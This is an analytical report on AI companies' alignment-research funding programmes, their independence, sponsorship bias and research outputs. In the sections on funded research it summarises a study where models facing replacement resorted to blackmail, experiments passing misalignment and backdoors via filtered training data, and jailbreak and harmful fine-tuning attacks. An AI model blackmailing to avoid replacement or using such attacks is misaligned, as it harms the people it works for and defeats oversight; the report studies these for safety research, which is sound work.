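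The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) for cybersecurity research, part of its open second round, promised: "Critical views of AISF funders will not preclude research proposals from being awarded funds." No other programme in the table states such a clear protection for critics. But the fund made this promise before the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took it over. The promise may still hold, but it is now harder to believe.

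Some people in the field would rather have universities host the research. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study about research with human participants, a policy manager at a nonprofit described funding student fellowships at universities, which offer ethical oversight and neutrality. Another interviewee thought AI safety researchers were probably prejudiced against universities because they believe much of the good work has come from elsewhere.

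### Access to models

The fellowships offer little access to private systems, and OpenAI rules out "internal system access" for its fellows. The Frontier Model Forum set a stricter rule for the AI Safety Fund's first round: "Funding will only be awarded to projects researching deployed versions of those models." The second round kept that rule, and its cybersecurity call limited projects to one year and $600,000.

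Grantees can experiment on deployed models without a company's permission, and other researchers can repeat the experiments. The main drawback is that findings come too late to stop a model's release, and the company may have replaced the model before a one-year project ends.

Better access can come with more company control, as happened when Meta and academics studied the 2020 American election together. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, report that Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study period, but reviewers and editors didn't know about them when they assessed the research. An alignment researcher working inside a company could face the same problem,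 because only the company would know what else it had changed.

Credits create a milder dependence. Bosten and Kleinberg, in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), argue that universities studying language models are vulnerable because they increasingly rely on industry for data and compute. A laboratory that gets all its credits from one company has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if the company never asks for anything.

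### Publication and ownership

OpenAI's Superalignment terms required results to be made public. OpenAI also said that money for universities would generally be a "gift", a term universities normally use for money that gives the donor no rights over the results.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) are a useful comparison, though they belong to a different programme. Applicants keep the intellectual property in their proposals, but OpenAI may use winners' names and project descriptions in its promotional materials. The ownership clause doesn't mention later results.

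Anthropic wants fellows to produce something public, but its postings contain no terms on who owns the work or whether Anthropic reviews papers before publication. OpenAI's fellowship announcement doesn't cover these points either. It requires fellows to produce a substantial output, but not to publish it. The contracts that fellows sign may be more specific.

Some review would be reasonable, since a fellow who finds a way to break a model's safeguards should give the company time to repair them before publishing the method. The AI Safety Fund asked applicants to explain how they would handle security-sensitive discoveries, and it preferred open-source licences unless openness could cause harm or compromise privacy. Without a published rule, outsiders can't tell whether a company delayed a paper to protect security or to avoid embarrassment.

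Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published an *Independence and Transparency Policy* under which it refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or forbid an area of research. The fellowships lack such a rule. Transluce also discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees' personal holdings and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Readers may still worry about these donations, but they know how large they are. Anthropic and OpenAI could easily add a similar promise about editorial control to their fellowship contracts.

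### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medicine has the best evidence on how sponsors affect results, because researchers have run thousands of similar trials testing whether a treatment does better than the alternative. A sponsor can influence how researchers frame the question, design the study, analyse the data and describe the findings, according to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017).

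The main review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers compared more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

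| Outcome in company-sponsored studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to be of much use. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

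Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A reader who checked only for the usual errors would therefore miss the bias.

A company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by choosing a weak comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs or with a different dose of the same drug. None of those comparisons would show that a competitor's drug worked better. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which could be an innocent explanation for some of the gap in Cochrane's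 figures.

Sharing the cost with other funders may reduce the bias. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry and 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. This is mildly encouraging for pooled funds such as The Alignment Project, but 80% is still high, and the two groups of trials may have tested different kinds of treatment.

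Industry-funded studies don't always report larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs reported larger benefits when industry wasn't paying. A plausible reason is that a company wants to know whether its drug works before spending heavily on human trials. Even so, 18 of the 19 sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others.

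Alignment research may often resemble the animal studies more than the human trials. A company that plans to rely on a method for detecting deception needs to know if the method fails, so it has a strong reason to want accurate results. That reason weakens once the company wants to cite the method to reassure customers or regulators. A study could then reach a favourable result through a weak comparison, such as testing the detector only on models that don't try to evade it.

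### Which mechanisms could affect alignment research

The most plausible danger is that companies influence which questions researchers study, because this requires no misconduct. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest researchers whose existing methods or interests suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. Drug companies, for instance, supported scientists whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective, and the funding helped some of those scientists become leaders in their field. OpenAI's selection of Superalignment grantees could have had a similar effect, though nobody has shown that it did.

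Studies of other fields disagree about how much sponsors change research topics. In one study, described in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40% of food companies' research projects covered lack of exercise, while 10% covered highly processed food. But *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded research and the rest. It examined studies that follow groups of people over time, and few of them disclosed food-industry money, so a real difference could have been hard to detect.

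Social media research is a closer parallel, because companies control much of the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature* and related journals and found that 49% had at least one author with recent funding, employment or collaboration ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. The study can't establish whether the companies changed researchers' interests or chose researchers whose interests already suited them.

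Much of this money is also hard to trace. The same team checked the CVs of academic editors and found that only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them could be identified from published papers or public award lists. A study of alignment funding would probably face the same difficulty, especially with gifts to universities.

Research on AI itself is more relevant to the question but does not settle it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' papers increasingly concerned alignment and testing before release. Only 4% dealt with high-stakes issues in deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses.

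That figure is consistent with companies avoiding awkward questions about their products, but the universities' share was only 6%. Such research is difficult for outsiders because it needs data on how people use the models. Strauss and colleagues also compared companies with universities, not company-funded researchers with independent ones, and some of the university authors may have had company grants.

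*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies had more influence on later research than other papers, but were more insular in their citations and relied more on recent work. If the same is true in alignment, a company could shape the field's agenda by funding a few widely read papers. But the study covers AI research in general, and good researchers may attract both citations and company money.

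No published study appears to compare the findings of company-funded alignment research with those of independent research on the same question. Researchers could start by collecting evaluations of one widely tested safety method and comparing the results by funder. Pooling the papers would be harder than in medicine because alignment papers vary so much in their models and measures.

Selective publication is also possible, but the available figures can't show whether it happens. Anthropic says that over 65% of its roughly 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship. That leaves up to about 70 who haven't, including some who started only recently and others whose projects failed. In a mid-2026 posting, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts "produced papers". The 65% figure may be lower because it includes newer cohorts, or because some fellows wrote papers but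 didn't publish them.

Researchers may also avoid a subject to improve their chances of further funding. OpenAI told graduate students that it hoped to continue their one-year awards if the programme went well, and it reserved the right to pay some longer grants annually after a light review. These terms are normal for research grants. Government agencies also renew funding for people whose work they like, but a company may have a commercial interest in the findings as well.

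For Anthropic's fellows, the prospect of a job is probably a stronger incentive than renewal, since more than a third of past fellows have joined the company. Bak-Coleman (2026) raises a similar concern about outside evaluators in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. In his invented example, the company an evaluator is assessing offers him a job at four times his salary, and he gives it a favourable report. Bak-Coleman argues that a new independence standard for evaluators doesn't cover pending job offers and can't stop companies from using future access as leverage.

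His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, documents many financial and career ties between AI companies, charities and evaluators, but it doesn't identify a finding that anyone changed because of them. For fellows, it's unclear even whether such ties would make findings more or less favourable to the company. Someone who hopes to join Anthropic's safety team might impress it most by finding a serious flaw in Claude. The hope of a job may therefore do more to draw fellows towards subjects their mentors care about than to make their results flatter the company.

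### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's fellows have found serious flaws in Claude and published them. The clearest example is a study of agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent deliberately acts against the organisation using it. Fellows helped to test 16 frontier models in simulated workplaces where the models could read sensitive information and send emails without a person's approval. The researchers then told a model that it would be replaced, or gave it a goal that conflicted with the simulated company's. Models from different developers, including Anthropic, resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail.

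The researchers designed these situations to put the models under pressure, so the results don't show how often a model would blackmail somebody in ordinary use. They are still embarrassing for a company that sells AI agents to businesses. Anthropic nevertheless features the study on the page where it recruits new fellows, which shows that it doesn't suppress every damaging result.

Publishing the findings may have harmed Anthropic less than it seems. Customers had little reason to switch to a competitor whose models also misbehaved, and the findings support Anthropic's public position that advanced AI is dangerous and needs more safety research. A study that found blackmail only in Claude would have been a much harder test of Anthropic's willingness to publish.

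One study also can't rule out occasional suppression. If fellows produced ten embarrassing results and Anthropic blocked three, outsiders would see seven frank papers and might reasonably conclude that the company had blocked nothing.

The study is even weaker evidence about which questions fellows never get to study, because it examined misaligned behaviour in AI agents, which was already one of Anthropic's research interests. A mentor would have less reason to pitch a project on whether Anthropic released a model before its safety tests justified doing so, or on whether heavy users become dependent on Claude. There is no public evidence that a fellow proposed either project and was refused, but a fellow who expected a refusal might never have proposed one.

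Medicine partly addresses this problem with trial registries, where researchers record a study before they know its results. Anthropic could publish a short description of each fellow's project in the first month, with a delay for sensitive security work, and later report what became of it. Outsiders could then count the projects that never led to a paper. To learn which questions the company passed over, they would also need a list of the ideas that fellows suggested and mentors declined. Even that list would omit projects that fellows thought it pointless to suggest, so somebody without a stake in Anthropic would have to fund those.

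## What the funded research found, and whether it would have been done anyway

The projects that Anthropic's mentors approved have led to a lot of published work, though the headline figures are less impressive than they look. In the University of Chicago's notice for students, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, the claim that over 80% of fellows produced papers covers only one early cohort. An older copy of Anthropic's programme page identifies that cohort as the small pilot, so the 80% could mean as few as nine people. The newer figure is over 65% of more than 200 fellows, which means at least 130 people.

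Anthropic originally wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. Even the first cohort may have missed that target, but a programme in which every project succeeded would probably be taking too few risks.

Counting papers is a poor way to judge the research. Several fellows can share one paper, and "published work" can also mean software or a test for models. Counting also gives an unused result the same weight as one that changes how a company protects its products. A better measure is whether other researchers could repeat a finding or chose to use a tool. Anthropic's recruitment page features three projects that outsiders can check this way. Anthropic picked them as examples, so they are probably better than the typical fellow's work.

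### A preference that passes through numbers

Companies often train a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model, a process called distillation. Two fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, worked with seven co-authors to find out what else the student learns. In one experiment, they told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that hinted at owls, trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining numbers, and asked that copy to name its favourite animal.

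Student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The researchers called this effect subliminal learning. When they used a misaligned teacher, its student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data. A company that screens its training data for harmful content could therefore miss a fault that one model passes to another.

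*Nature* published the paper in April 2026, and other researchers have since tested the effect. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and added actors, politicians and chess moves. In the strongest case, a student of Alibaba's Qwen model gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student with an ordinary teacher. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from an ordinary teacher's. It did barely better than chance, which supports the original warning about filters.

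However, the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen and almost absent in Ministral, a European model. Even in Qwen, student models trained on numbers from teacher models with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) posed a more serious challenge in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" determines how much it can learn. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also weakened when they changed the standing instructions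 the model saw during training. At rank 32, removing those instructions cut the rate from 50% to 13%.

The successful replication doesn't resolve this objection, because van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, at rank 8. Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation on GPT-4.1, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. It is therefore unclear whether the strongest original results depend on LoRA.

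*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason why some traits transfer from a teacher model to a student model and others don't. Researchers can often push a model towards a trait by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. On this account, the student learns to imitate its teacher by acquiring something like the teacher's vector. Traits that researchers couldn't produce by steering, such as a love of raccoons or frogs, also failed to transfer. Part of each vector is specific to one model, which would explain why a different model usually learns little from the same training data.

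That limit isn't absolute. The forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing a positive view of Stalin, Ronald Reagan or New York City between unrelated models, using normal-looking text. Ordinary prose can carry an attitude in ways a list of numbers can't, so this may partly be a different effect. In October, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reported passing on a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) and a tendency to hack during tasks. Its results were also sensitive to the exact set-up.

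The fellows found a real effect, but it is more fragile than the first results suggested, and nobody has shown that it causes harm in a commercial model. The fellowship was still worthwhile because it gave other researchers a clear, cheap experiment to repeat, and several teams learned more by trying to explain the effect.

### Tools for tracing a model's steps

Two other fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built software that lets outsiders examine how a model reaches an answer. A language model's internal signals are hard to interpret because each one may respond to many unrelated ideas. The software uses separate models called transcoders to re-express parts of the computation as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one idea. The software then calculates how strongly each feature influences later features and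 the final answer, and draws these influences as a graph.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated *circuit-tracer* on a small Gemma model, using a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. To check that the step mattered, they suppressed the Texas features and strengthened those for California. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

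The graphs leave a lot out. The software treats the model's attention (which earlier words it draws on) as fixed, so the graphs often don't show why the model drew on those words. Each graph explains one prompt, and people have to label most features by hand. The largest model that Hanna and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters.

Other researchers have adopted the software quickly. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, described a joint project by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and the interpretability groups Goodfire and Decode Research. Four teams shared the work of comparing eleven kinds of transcoder. Neuronpedia (2026), the website that hosts a no-code version, reported that the software now supports transcoders trained at Meta. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to models that process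 images, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses AI to reduce the work of labelling. SourcePulse's *circuit-tracer* also counts 2,210 "stars", or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, but these are weaker evidence of adoption because adding a star takes one click.

The fellows' contribution was narrower than Anthropic's recruitment page implies. Anthropic writes on that page that fellows "introduced a new method" for tracing a model's thoughts and then released it. Hanna and colleagues credit the method to an earlier paper led by Emmanuel Ameisen, one of their mentors. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise separates the company's research from the public release, which the fellows led. Making a method usable by others is valuable, but researchers often neglect it because it earns less credit than a discovery.

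### From a jailbreak study to Claude's safeguards

The third project had the most direct effect on a product. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide help it would normally refuse. Developers usually try to build a defence that stops every jailbreak, and attackers usually find a way around it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how well a company could defend its model if it expected some attacks to succeed and concentrated on blocking repeats.

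"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" tested five defences against six kinds of attack. For each kind, a language model was given successful examples and wrote 1,000 similar attacks aimed at different harmful requests. These were then used to improve a filter that reads users' prompts before the main model does. With just one example of each kind of attack, the best defence cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. Against new variants, such as the same request in Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

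Those results depend on the company detecting a successful jailbreak afterwards, which Peng and colleagues assumed it could do. Detection is harder if an attacker makes only a few attempts. A 15-fold reduction could also leave too much risk if a single successful attack helped somebody build a weapon.

Anthropic used the technique when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards to keep it from helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's own rules required it to be able to fix new jailbreaks quickly. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes using proliferation to strengthen its filters within "days to weeks" of a discovery, and cites the study as an important reason to think this is feasible. The filters came from separate work, and rapid response was the plan for repairing them when they failed.

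The project is weak evidence of what the fellowship achieved, although Anthropic credits it to a fellow. Peng's paper appeared in November 2024, four months before the first cohort started. The work began at MATS, and MATS, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic funded it. Peng already listed Anthropic as an affiliation on the paper, and has since mentored fellows there. He may have continued the research as a fellow, but the fellowship did not produce the study that the safeguards report cites. Defending against jailbreaks is also mainly a way to prevent misuse, so it belongs to AI safety more clearly than to alignment.

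### A Princeton paper and a virology test

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed a basic weakness in how companies trained their models: safety training mainly changed the first few words of an answer. Qi and Panda, both then at Princeton, acknowledged a Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI.

A version of Meta's Llama 2 that had received no safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 dangerous requests. When the researchers forced each answer to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2%. The safety-trained version could therefore look safe just by learning to open with a refusal. An attacker could exploit this by forcing a different opening. When the first few words of a harmful answer were already in place, safety-trained models completed it more than half the time.

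The same weakness made the safety training easy to remove. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the safe version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and after only six updates to its parameters the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 88%. They also found that training models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals often made the models harder to attack. The experiments used old, small models, so the figures don't describe current products. But the paper identified one cause behind several attacks that researchers had been studying separately.

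The AI Safety Fund's best-documented result is the Virology Capabilities Test, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The biosecurity group SecureBio built the test with the fund's support. It has 322 questions that combine text with images, including original photographs and micrographs. They test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory, which is more relevant to misuse than whether it can recall textbook facts. Experts checked the questions, and safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use them.

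A test like this is useful even if it never improves a model, because a company can use the score to decide when a release needs stronger safeguards. But a high score doesn't prove that a novice could carry out the work. To study that, the Forum and the charity Sentinel Bio are paying for a laboratory experiment that compares beginners who have AI help with beginners who have only the internet. Whether and when the results are published will depend on a review by independent security experts.

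Citations and replications are poor measures of this kind of test, because its builders have good reason to restrict access to it. The number of release decisions the test influenced would be a better measure, but only the companies know that number.

### Would the work have happened without the companies?

A useful result doesn't prove that the funding was necessary. OpenAI had promised to decide on Superalignment grants by mid-March 2024, and the Princeton paper came out that June. Eight researchers are unlikely to have run so many experiments from scratch in three months, so the project was probably under way before any money arrived. Three of the eight worked at Google DeepMind, which had its own reasons to support the work.

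Other funders were interested too. FAR.AI runs a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, and its *Grantmaking* page lists an award to Panda for protecting models against jailbreaks, forced openings and harmful retraining. That project is close to a continuation of the Princeton paper. The OpenAI grant may have paid for extra computing or later papers, but this line of research probably didn't depend on it.

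The other projects differ in how much they owed to the companies:

| Project | Reasons to think it needed company support | Reasons to think it would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal learning | Anthropic fellows led it | A charity funded later work by two of the co-authors |
| Circuit-tracing software | The method's inventors mentored the fellows | EleutherAI released its own version at about the same time |
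| Rapid response | Anthropic helped to fund it and put it into use | It began at MATS, with charitable money |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The fund paid for it | Companies needed such tests for their own release decisions |

Nobody had publicly released an implementation of circuit tracing when the fellows began, but EleutherAI's version means that researchers would soon have had something to use. Hanna had already worked on finding circuits in language models at the University of Amsterdam, so he would probably have stayed in interpretability without Anthropic's money. He might not have had regular access to the people who invented the method, though. Lin reports that Anthropic also spent a lot of time helping other organisations implement it correctly. Its staff's knowledge may have been the contribution least likely to have come from elsewhere, since a charity can't supply that by giving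 a grant.

Even so, charities can fund research guided by expert mentors. Open Philanthropy recommended $645,750 for FAR.AI to support independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez, a co-author of the rapid response study. Anthropic also completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the year before it announced the fellowship. Some of the fellows' papers would therefore have appeared under a less formal arrangement. But Anthropic went from about a dozen projects a year to more than 200 fellows in under two years, and informal collaborations are unlikely to have grown as fast.

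The fellowship's effect probably depends on the fellow. An engineer who had never done safety research might well have stayed in their old job, but someone with several publications and an offer from MATS would have entered the field anyway. Anthropic admits only about 2% of applicants, by Kidd's recollection, and people that good often have other options. Selecting so strictly improves the fellowship's results, but it probably also means that more of the fellows would have done safety research without it.

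If the programme has cost $25 million and 130 fellows have published, it has cost roughly $190,000 for each fellow with published work. If half of them would have done equally good safety research elsewhere, the cost per additional researcher doubles to about $385,000. Mentors would also have spent some of their time on their own research, so the net gain is smaller still.

OpenAI has a better case for its gift to The Alignment Project, which went to teams that reviewers had already vetted. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects. An extra £12 million, almost half of it from OpenAI, raised the number to 60. Unless another donor would have replaced OpenAI's money, about a dozen teams got grants from this fund that they otherwise wouldn't have.

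Some of those teams might have found funding elsewhere. Grants are most likely to add to alignment research when they draw people in from other fields. Bergemann and Morris hold named professorships at Yale and MIT, so they would have been doing research without a grant, but they might have spent the time on another problem in economics.

The large number of applications is only limited evidence that the research depended on these grants. OpenAI and the British fund each rejected more than 90% of their applicants, but a researcher can submit the same idea to several funders or do the project on a university salary.

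### How much money other funders offer

Researchers now have more alternatives to company funding than they did when OpenAI launched its Superalignment grants. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran an open competition in 2025 whose grants ranged from quick payments for model credits to starting capital for new organisations. Applicants needed to write only 300 words for the first stage, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State, won two of Open Philanthropy's safety grants (*TDAI Faculty Member, Huan Sun, Attracts Funding from Open Philanthropy*, 2025). Schmidt Sciences also funds universities directly. It supports a project involving UT Austin on removing sensitive knowledge from a model's reasoning as well as its final answers.

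The largest philanthropic grants are much bigger than the companies' programmes. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a September 2025 grant of $28.7 million over three years for research staff, a fellowship and a governance team.

| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $160 million, part of it conditional | Announced 2026 |
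| Open Philanthropy to FAR.AI | $28.7 million | Three years from September 2025 |
| The Alignment Project, all donors | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | First round, 2025–26 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About $25 million, estimated | Since March 2025 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million announced | 2024 |

The two philanthropic grants total $189 million, nearly six times the estimated cost of the Anthropic fellowship and OpenAI's British gift combined. The comparison is rough because the grants cover different periods and FAR.AI's grant pays for more than alignment. The British fund mixes public, charitable and company money, so its total isn't a measure of government spending.

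Company money mattered more in 2024 than it does today. The $10 million that OpenAI and Schmidt announced was close to the $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight that year, by Transformer's count. It's unclear whether that count included the $12 million for FAR.AI's grant programme, which Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* dates to June 2024. Either way, a university laboratory that lost OpenAI's support would have had fewer other funders to approach than it would now.

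The companies' money can still be useful as other funding grows. Coefficient Giving's $160 million goes to a single organisation, so it doesn't help a doctoral student elsewhere who has a promising idea. A larger stipend can't replace a mentor at Anthropic either. As money becomes easier to find, companies can contribute more by providing experienced staff, computing power and better model access.

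### Comparing winners with near misses

A good way to test whether the research would have been done anyway would be to track the applicants who didn't get funding. Anthropic's publication and hiring figures cover only the people it accepted, most of whom would probably have done well without the programme. Comparing them with everyone it rejected would exaggerate the programme's effect, because many of the rejected applicants were weaker.

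Researchers can reduce that problem by comparing only applicants close to the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a panel ranks 101 proposals and has money for 60. The proposals in 60th and 61st place are probably about equally good, but only one gets a grant. If teams just above the line later do much more alignment research than teams just below it, the grant is the most likely reason.

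The Alignment Project is well placed to try this, since it shortlisted exactly that many proposals and funded 60. It would need the reviewers' original scores and a record of any cases where the moderation board overruled them. Two years later, somebody could check whether each team had carried out its project, who had paid for it, and whether its members still worked on alignment. Experts could also judge the results without knowing which teams had won grants.

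The main weakness would be the small sample. For example, 12 of the 15 teams just above the line might finish their projects, compared with 8 of the 15 just below it. Even if the grants made no difference, the funded teams would do at least that much better about one time in eight. The fund would have to combine several rounds, or pool its data with other funders, to get a clear answer.

Anthropic has far more data. If its 2% acceptance rate held across all cohorts, its 200 fellows came from about 10,000 applications, so many people probably narrowly missed a place. But it selects partly on interviews and references, and may not give each applicant a single score. It could solve this by choosing at random among candidates whom its interviewers can't separate. A lottery for the last 20 places in each cohort would require little from Anthropic and give a fairer comparison than any ranking.

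Either method would measure the effect on borderline applicants, who may differ from the best ones. A strong candidate with three other offers probably gains less from a fellowship than someone who barely got in. The result could also overstate the benefit to the whole field. If a winner turns down a place at MATS, someone else takes it, and if a rejected team wins a charity's grant, another team loses out. To measure the effect on the field, researchers would have to track applicants across several programmes at once, which would require the companies and charities to share their applicant lists.

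## How long the programmes last and what ends them

Few of the programmes have held the several application rounds needed to compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. The AI Safety Fund, the oldest of the six main programmes, has held two rounds in three years. Only the Anthropic Fellows Program recruits regularly. Three older schemes run by OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained outsiders in AI generally rather than in alignment, but their longer histories are useful evidence about why companies continue or stop funding such programmes.

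| Programme | Opened | Rounds or cohorts | Latest known activity | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind master's scholarships | 2017 | Repeated | 2026 awards, through outside bodies | Applications for 2026 closed |
| OpenAI Scholars | 2018 | Four | Final projects, May 2021 | Appears to have ended |
| OpenAI Fellows | 2018 | At least two | Selection of another cohort, December 2018 | Appears to have ended |
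| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Two | List of second-round recipients, December 2025 | Spending what remains |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | One | Payments during 2024 | No second call known |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | March 2025 | At least four | October 2026 deadline for the January 2027 cohort | Running |
| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | One | 60 grants, February 2026 | Second round unlikely in 2026 |
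| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | April 2026 | One | First term began in September 2026 | Term ends on 5 February 2027 |
| Multi-agent safety fund | June 2026 | One | Applications closed in August 2026 | No recipients announced |

### The earlier schemes

OpenAI started its Scholars programme for people from groups under-represented in machine learning. The first eight scholars each completed a project in three months, and OpenAI planned to repeat the programme in 2019. The second class received $7,500 a month. OpenAI hoped to hire some of them, as it had from the first class, and to make the field more diverse. After the 2020 class, OpenAI promised to share details of the next one that autumn. The nine scholars who finished in May 2021 had spent six months on topics that included AI safety, according to OpenAI (2021). OpenAI doesn't appear to have held another class or explained why it stopped.

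The OpenAI Fellows scheme was a six-month apprenticeship inside the company's research teams. OpenAI (2018) reported in December that all six members of the first cohort had written or contributed to papers. By then a second class was at work and OpenAI was choosing the next. This scheme also seems to have ended without a public explanation.

Google DeepMind's scholarships pay for master's degrees in AI and related subjects. They have reached 26 universities in 13 countries, according to the Martingale Foundation's *Martingale Postgraduate Foundation Partners with Google DeepMind to Fund Scholarships*. The scholarships continue, but Google DeepMind has handed their administration to other organisations, and its *Making AI more accessible for the next generation* describes the original arrangement with universities in the past tense. Martingale, a British charity, runs the 2026 scholarships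 in the UK, and the Institute of International Education runs most of those abroad. Google DeepMind doesn't give a reason for the change.

### Funds meant to be spent once

OpenAI's Superalignment grants had a fixed budget and no promised second call, so closing after one round wouldn't necessarily mean the programme had failed. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the grants five months after launching them, but universities still received payments that year. The clearest candidate for a cut is the one-year student awards, which OpenAI had hoped to continue if the programme went well. It hasn't said whether it continued any of them. Students may also have lost their contacts at OpenAI, which had promised decisions by mid-March and had disbanded the team by the end of May.

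The AI Safety Fund also began with a fixed sum, and it was disrupted in June 2025 when its administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was winding down all its operations. Applications for the second round had already closed. The Frontier Model Forum took over as administrator and named the recipients that December. They already had their money by then, so the delay may not have slowed their work.

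The handover saved the second round. The fund's founders wanted to expand the field of AI safety research, but the Frontier Model Forum plans only narrow projects with the remaining money. The Forum has announced no new contributions from the four companies. The fund therefore seems to be a one-off that will end when its money runs out, unless its donors add more.

### The missing second round of The Alignment Project

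The UK AI Security Institute opened the fund on 30 July 2025. When it announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it wrote that the next round would open "this summer". The UK government made the same promise under the deputy prime minister's name. In March, the Institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. By mid-August, the Institute had changed its website to say that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

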